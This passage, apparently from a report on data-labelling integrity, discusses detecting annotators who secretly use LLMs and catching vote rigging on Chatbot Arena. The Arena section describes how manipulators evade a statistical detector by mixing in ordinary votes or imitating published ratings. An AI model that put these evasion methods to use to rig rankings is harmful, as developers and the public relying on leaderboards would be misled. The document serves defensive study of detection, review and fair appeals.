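The simulation also made detection easier than it may be in practice, because the LLM cheats copied every label and the manager used the same model as they did. When cheats are few or use many different models, older methods such as Dawid-Skene can work well, because those cheats' labels stand out from the rest. The researchers also warn that the method could reward the wrong agreement if LLMs become much better than people at the task. For matters of taste, a company may still want the human answer.

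### Testing votes on open sites

Open voting sites have less control over who supplies labels. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can compare responses from two anonymous models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) shows that coordinated votes can substantially shift such rankings. Chatbot Arena looks for users whose votes differ from past voting patterns.

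*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a statistical test for this. Past votes supply the probability P that a normal user would cast each of a user's votes. The test statistic is

T = −2 × Σ ln P(vote)

Unlikely votes raise a user's test statistic, T. A computer simulates many normal users with the same number of votes, and the p-value is the share of them whose T is at least as high. The site flags the user if the p-value is below 1%.

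Suppose a user votes on 50 pairs, and 80% of people prefer the same response in each. A normal user picks the less popular response about ten times, which gives a T of 50. The test flags anyone who picks it 18 times or more, where T is at least 72. This catches 98% of people who vote at random and flags only 0.6% of normal users. But it flags about half of sincere users who choose the less popular response 35% of the time, so we can't tell from a flag why someone votes unusually.

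The test also misses manipulators who imitate normal voters. In simulations with 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that the test worked against some simple forms of manipulation. When about a fifth of a manipulator's votes were ordinary, detection fell to 20%, but the manipulation lost less than 15% of its effect.

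As a defence against manipulation, Min and colleagues discarded votes against a strong favourite. Even when they discarded every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the most effective forms of manipulation still moved a model up by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest filter. The filter also removes sincere minority votes, as a cut-off on the reward gap does.

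A site can instead publish slightly altered ratings, so that manipulators who use them to imitate real voters will match the altered ratings rather than real voting patterns. Larger alterations make manipulators easier to detect but the public ranking less accurate. The site can also make manipulation more expensive, without having to judge voters' preferences, by requiring accounts and limiting votes per account.

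### Why most flagged annotators may be honest

Even a good detector can flag more honest annotators than cheats when cheating is rare. If 3% of a project's 1,000 annotators cheat, a check that catches 90% of cheats but also flags 5% of honest annotators would flag about 27 cheats and 49 honest annotators.

| | Annotators | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 30 | 27 |
| Honest | 970 | about 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 76 |

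Only 36% of the flagged annotators are cheats, so if the company dismissed everyone on the list, nearly two thirds of them would be innocent.

The same flag means different things in different workforces. With cheating rates like the 8% and 84% that Xu and Malkin estimated for Prolific and MTurk, 61% and 99% of flagged people would be cheats. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how much cheating there is, since this check would flag 50 people if nobody cheated. To correct for false alarms, the manager can use

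share of cheats = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

Here 7.55% of annotators are flagged, which gives the correct figure of 3%.

Repeated screening wrongly flags more annotators. If the company runs the check every month and the errors are independent, it will flag 46% of honest annotators at least once in a year.

These calculations need error rates that few projects know. A manager can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the check on people they have seen work carefully. The detection rate is harder to measure. Xu and Malkin had 88 student volunteers complete a pilot survey with or without an LLM, but some behaviour common among online participants, such as visiting other websites during the survey, did not occur in the controlled setting.

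### Several signals, human review and appeal

A second signal can greatly reduce false accusations. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will flag about 24 cheats and two honest annotators, so 91% of those flagged by both will be cheats. But the errors may have a common cause, such as experience, which may lead honest annotators to work fast and also write short, repetitive reasons. If the second signal flags half of the honest people whom the first one flagged, both will flag about 24 honest annotators, and only half of those flagged by both will be cheats. It is better to combine signals that fail for different reasons, such as unusual speed and poor results on known-answer items.

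A human reviewer should next judge a sample of the person's comparisons blind, as with suspect labels, before looking at the timing and other records. The reviewer also needs to know which tools the project allowed, since some projects permit AI assistants for checking facts.

One flag may be enough to set labels aside, because that is reversible, though in the example it would temporarily remove the work of about 5% of honest annotators. Dismissing annotators or withholding their pay requires much stronger evidence. Researchers do not always separate these decisions. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed LLM text, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld payment, even though the signals are unreliable. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected.

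An accused annotator also needs a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI use, because the explanation could help people hide it better. The risk is real, but nobody can answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The company could tell the annotator which labels are in question and what kind of misconduct it suspects, while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

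Asking the annotator to justify old labels is a weak test, since people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had not made. A supervised session with new comparisons is more informative. If the pattern that led to the flag, such as the person's speed, choice of longer responses or writing style, stays the same under supervision, it is probably how they normally work. Good work in the session shows only that they can do the task, and does not rule out earlier AI use.

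Appeals also help the company measure its errors. If 40 of the 76 flagged annotators win their appeals, at least 53% of the flags were wrong, assuming the appeals were decided correctly. The true share may be higher, because some honest annotators will leave without appealing.
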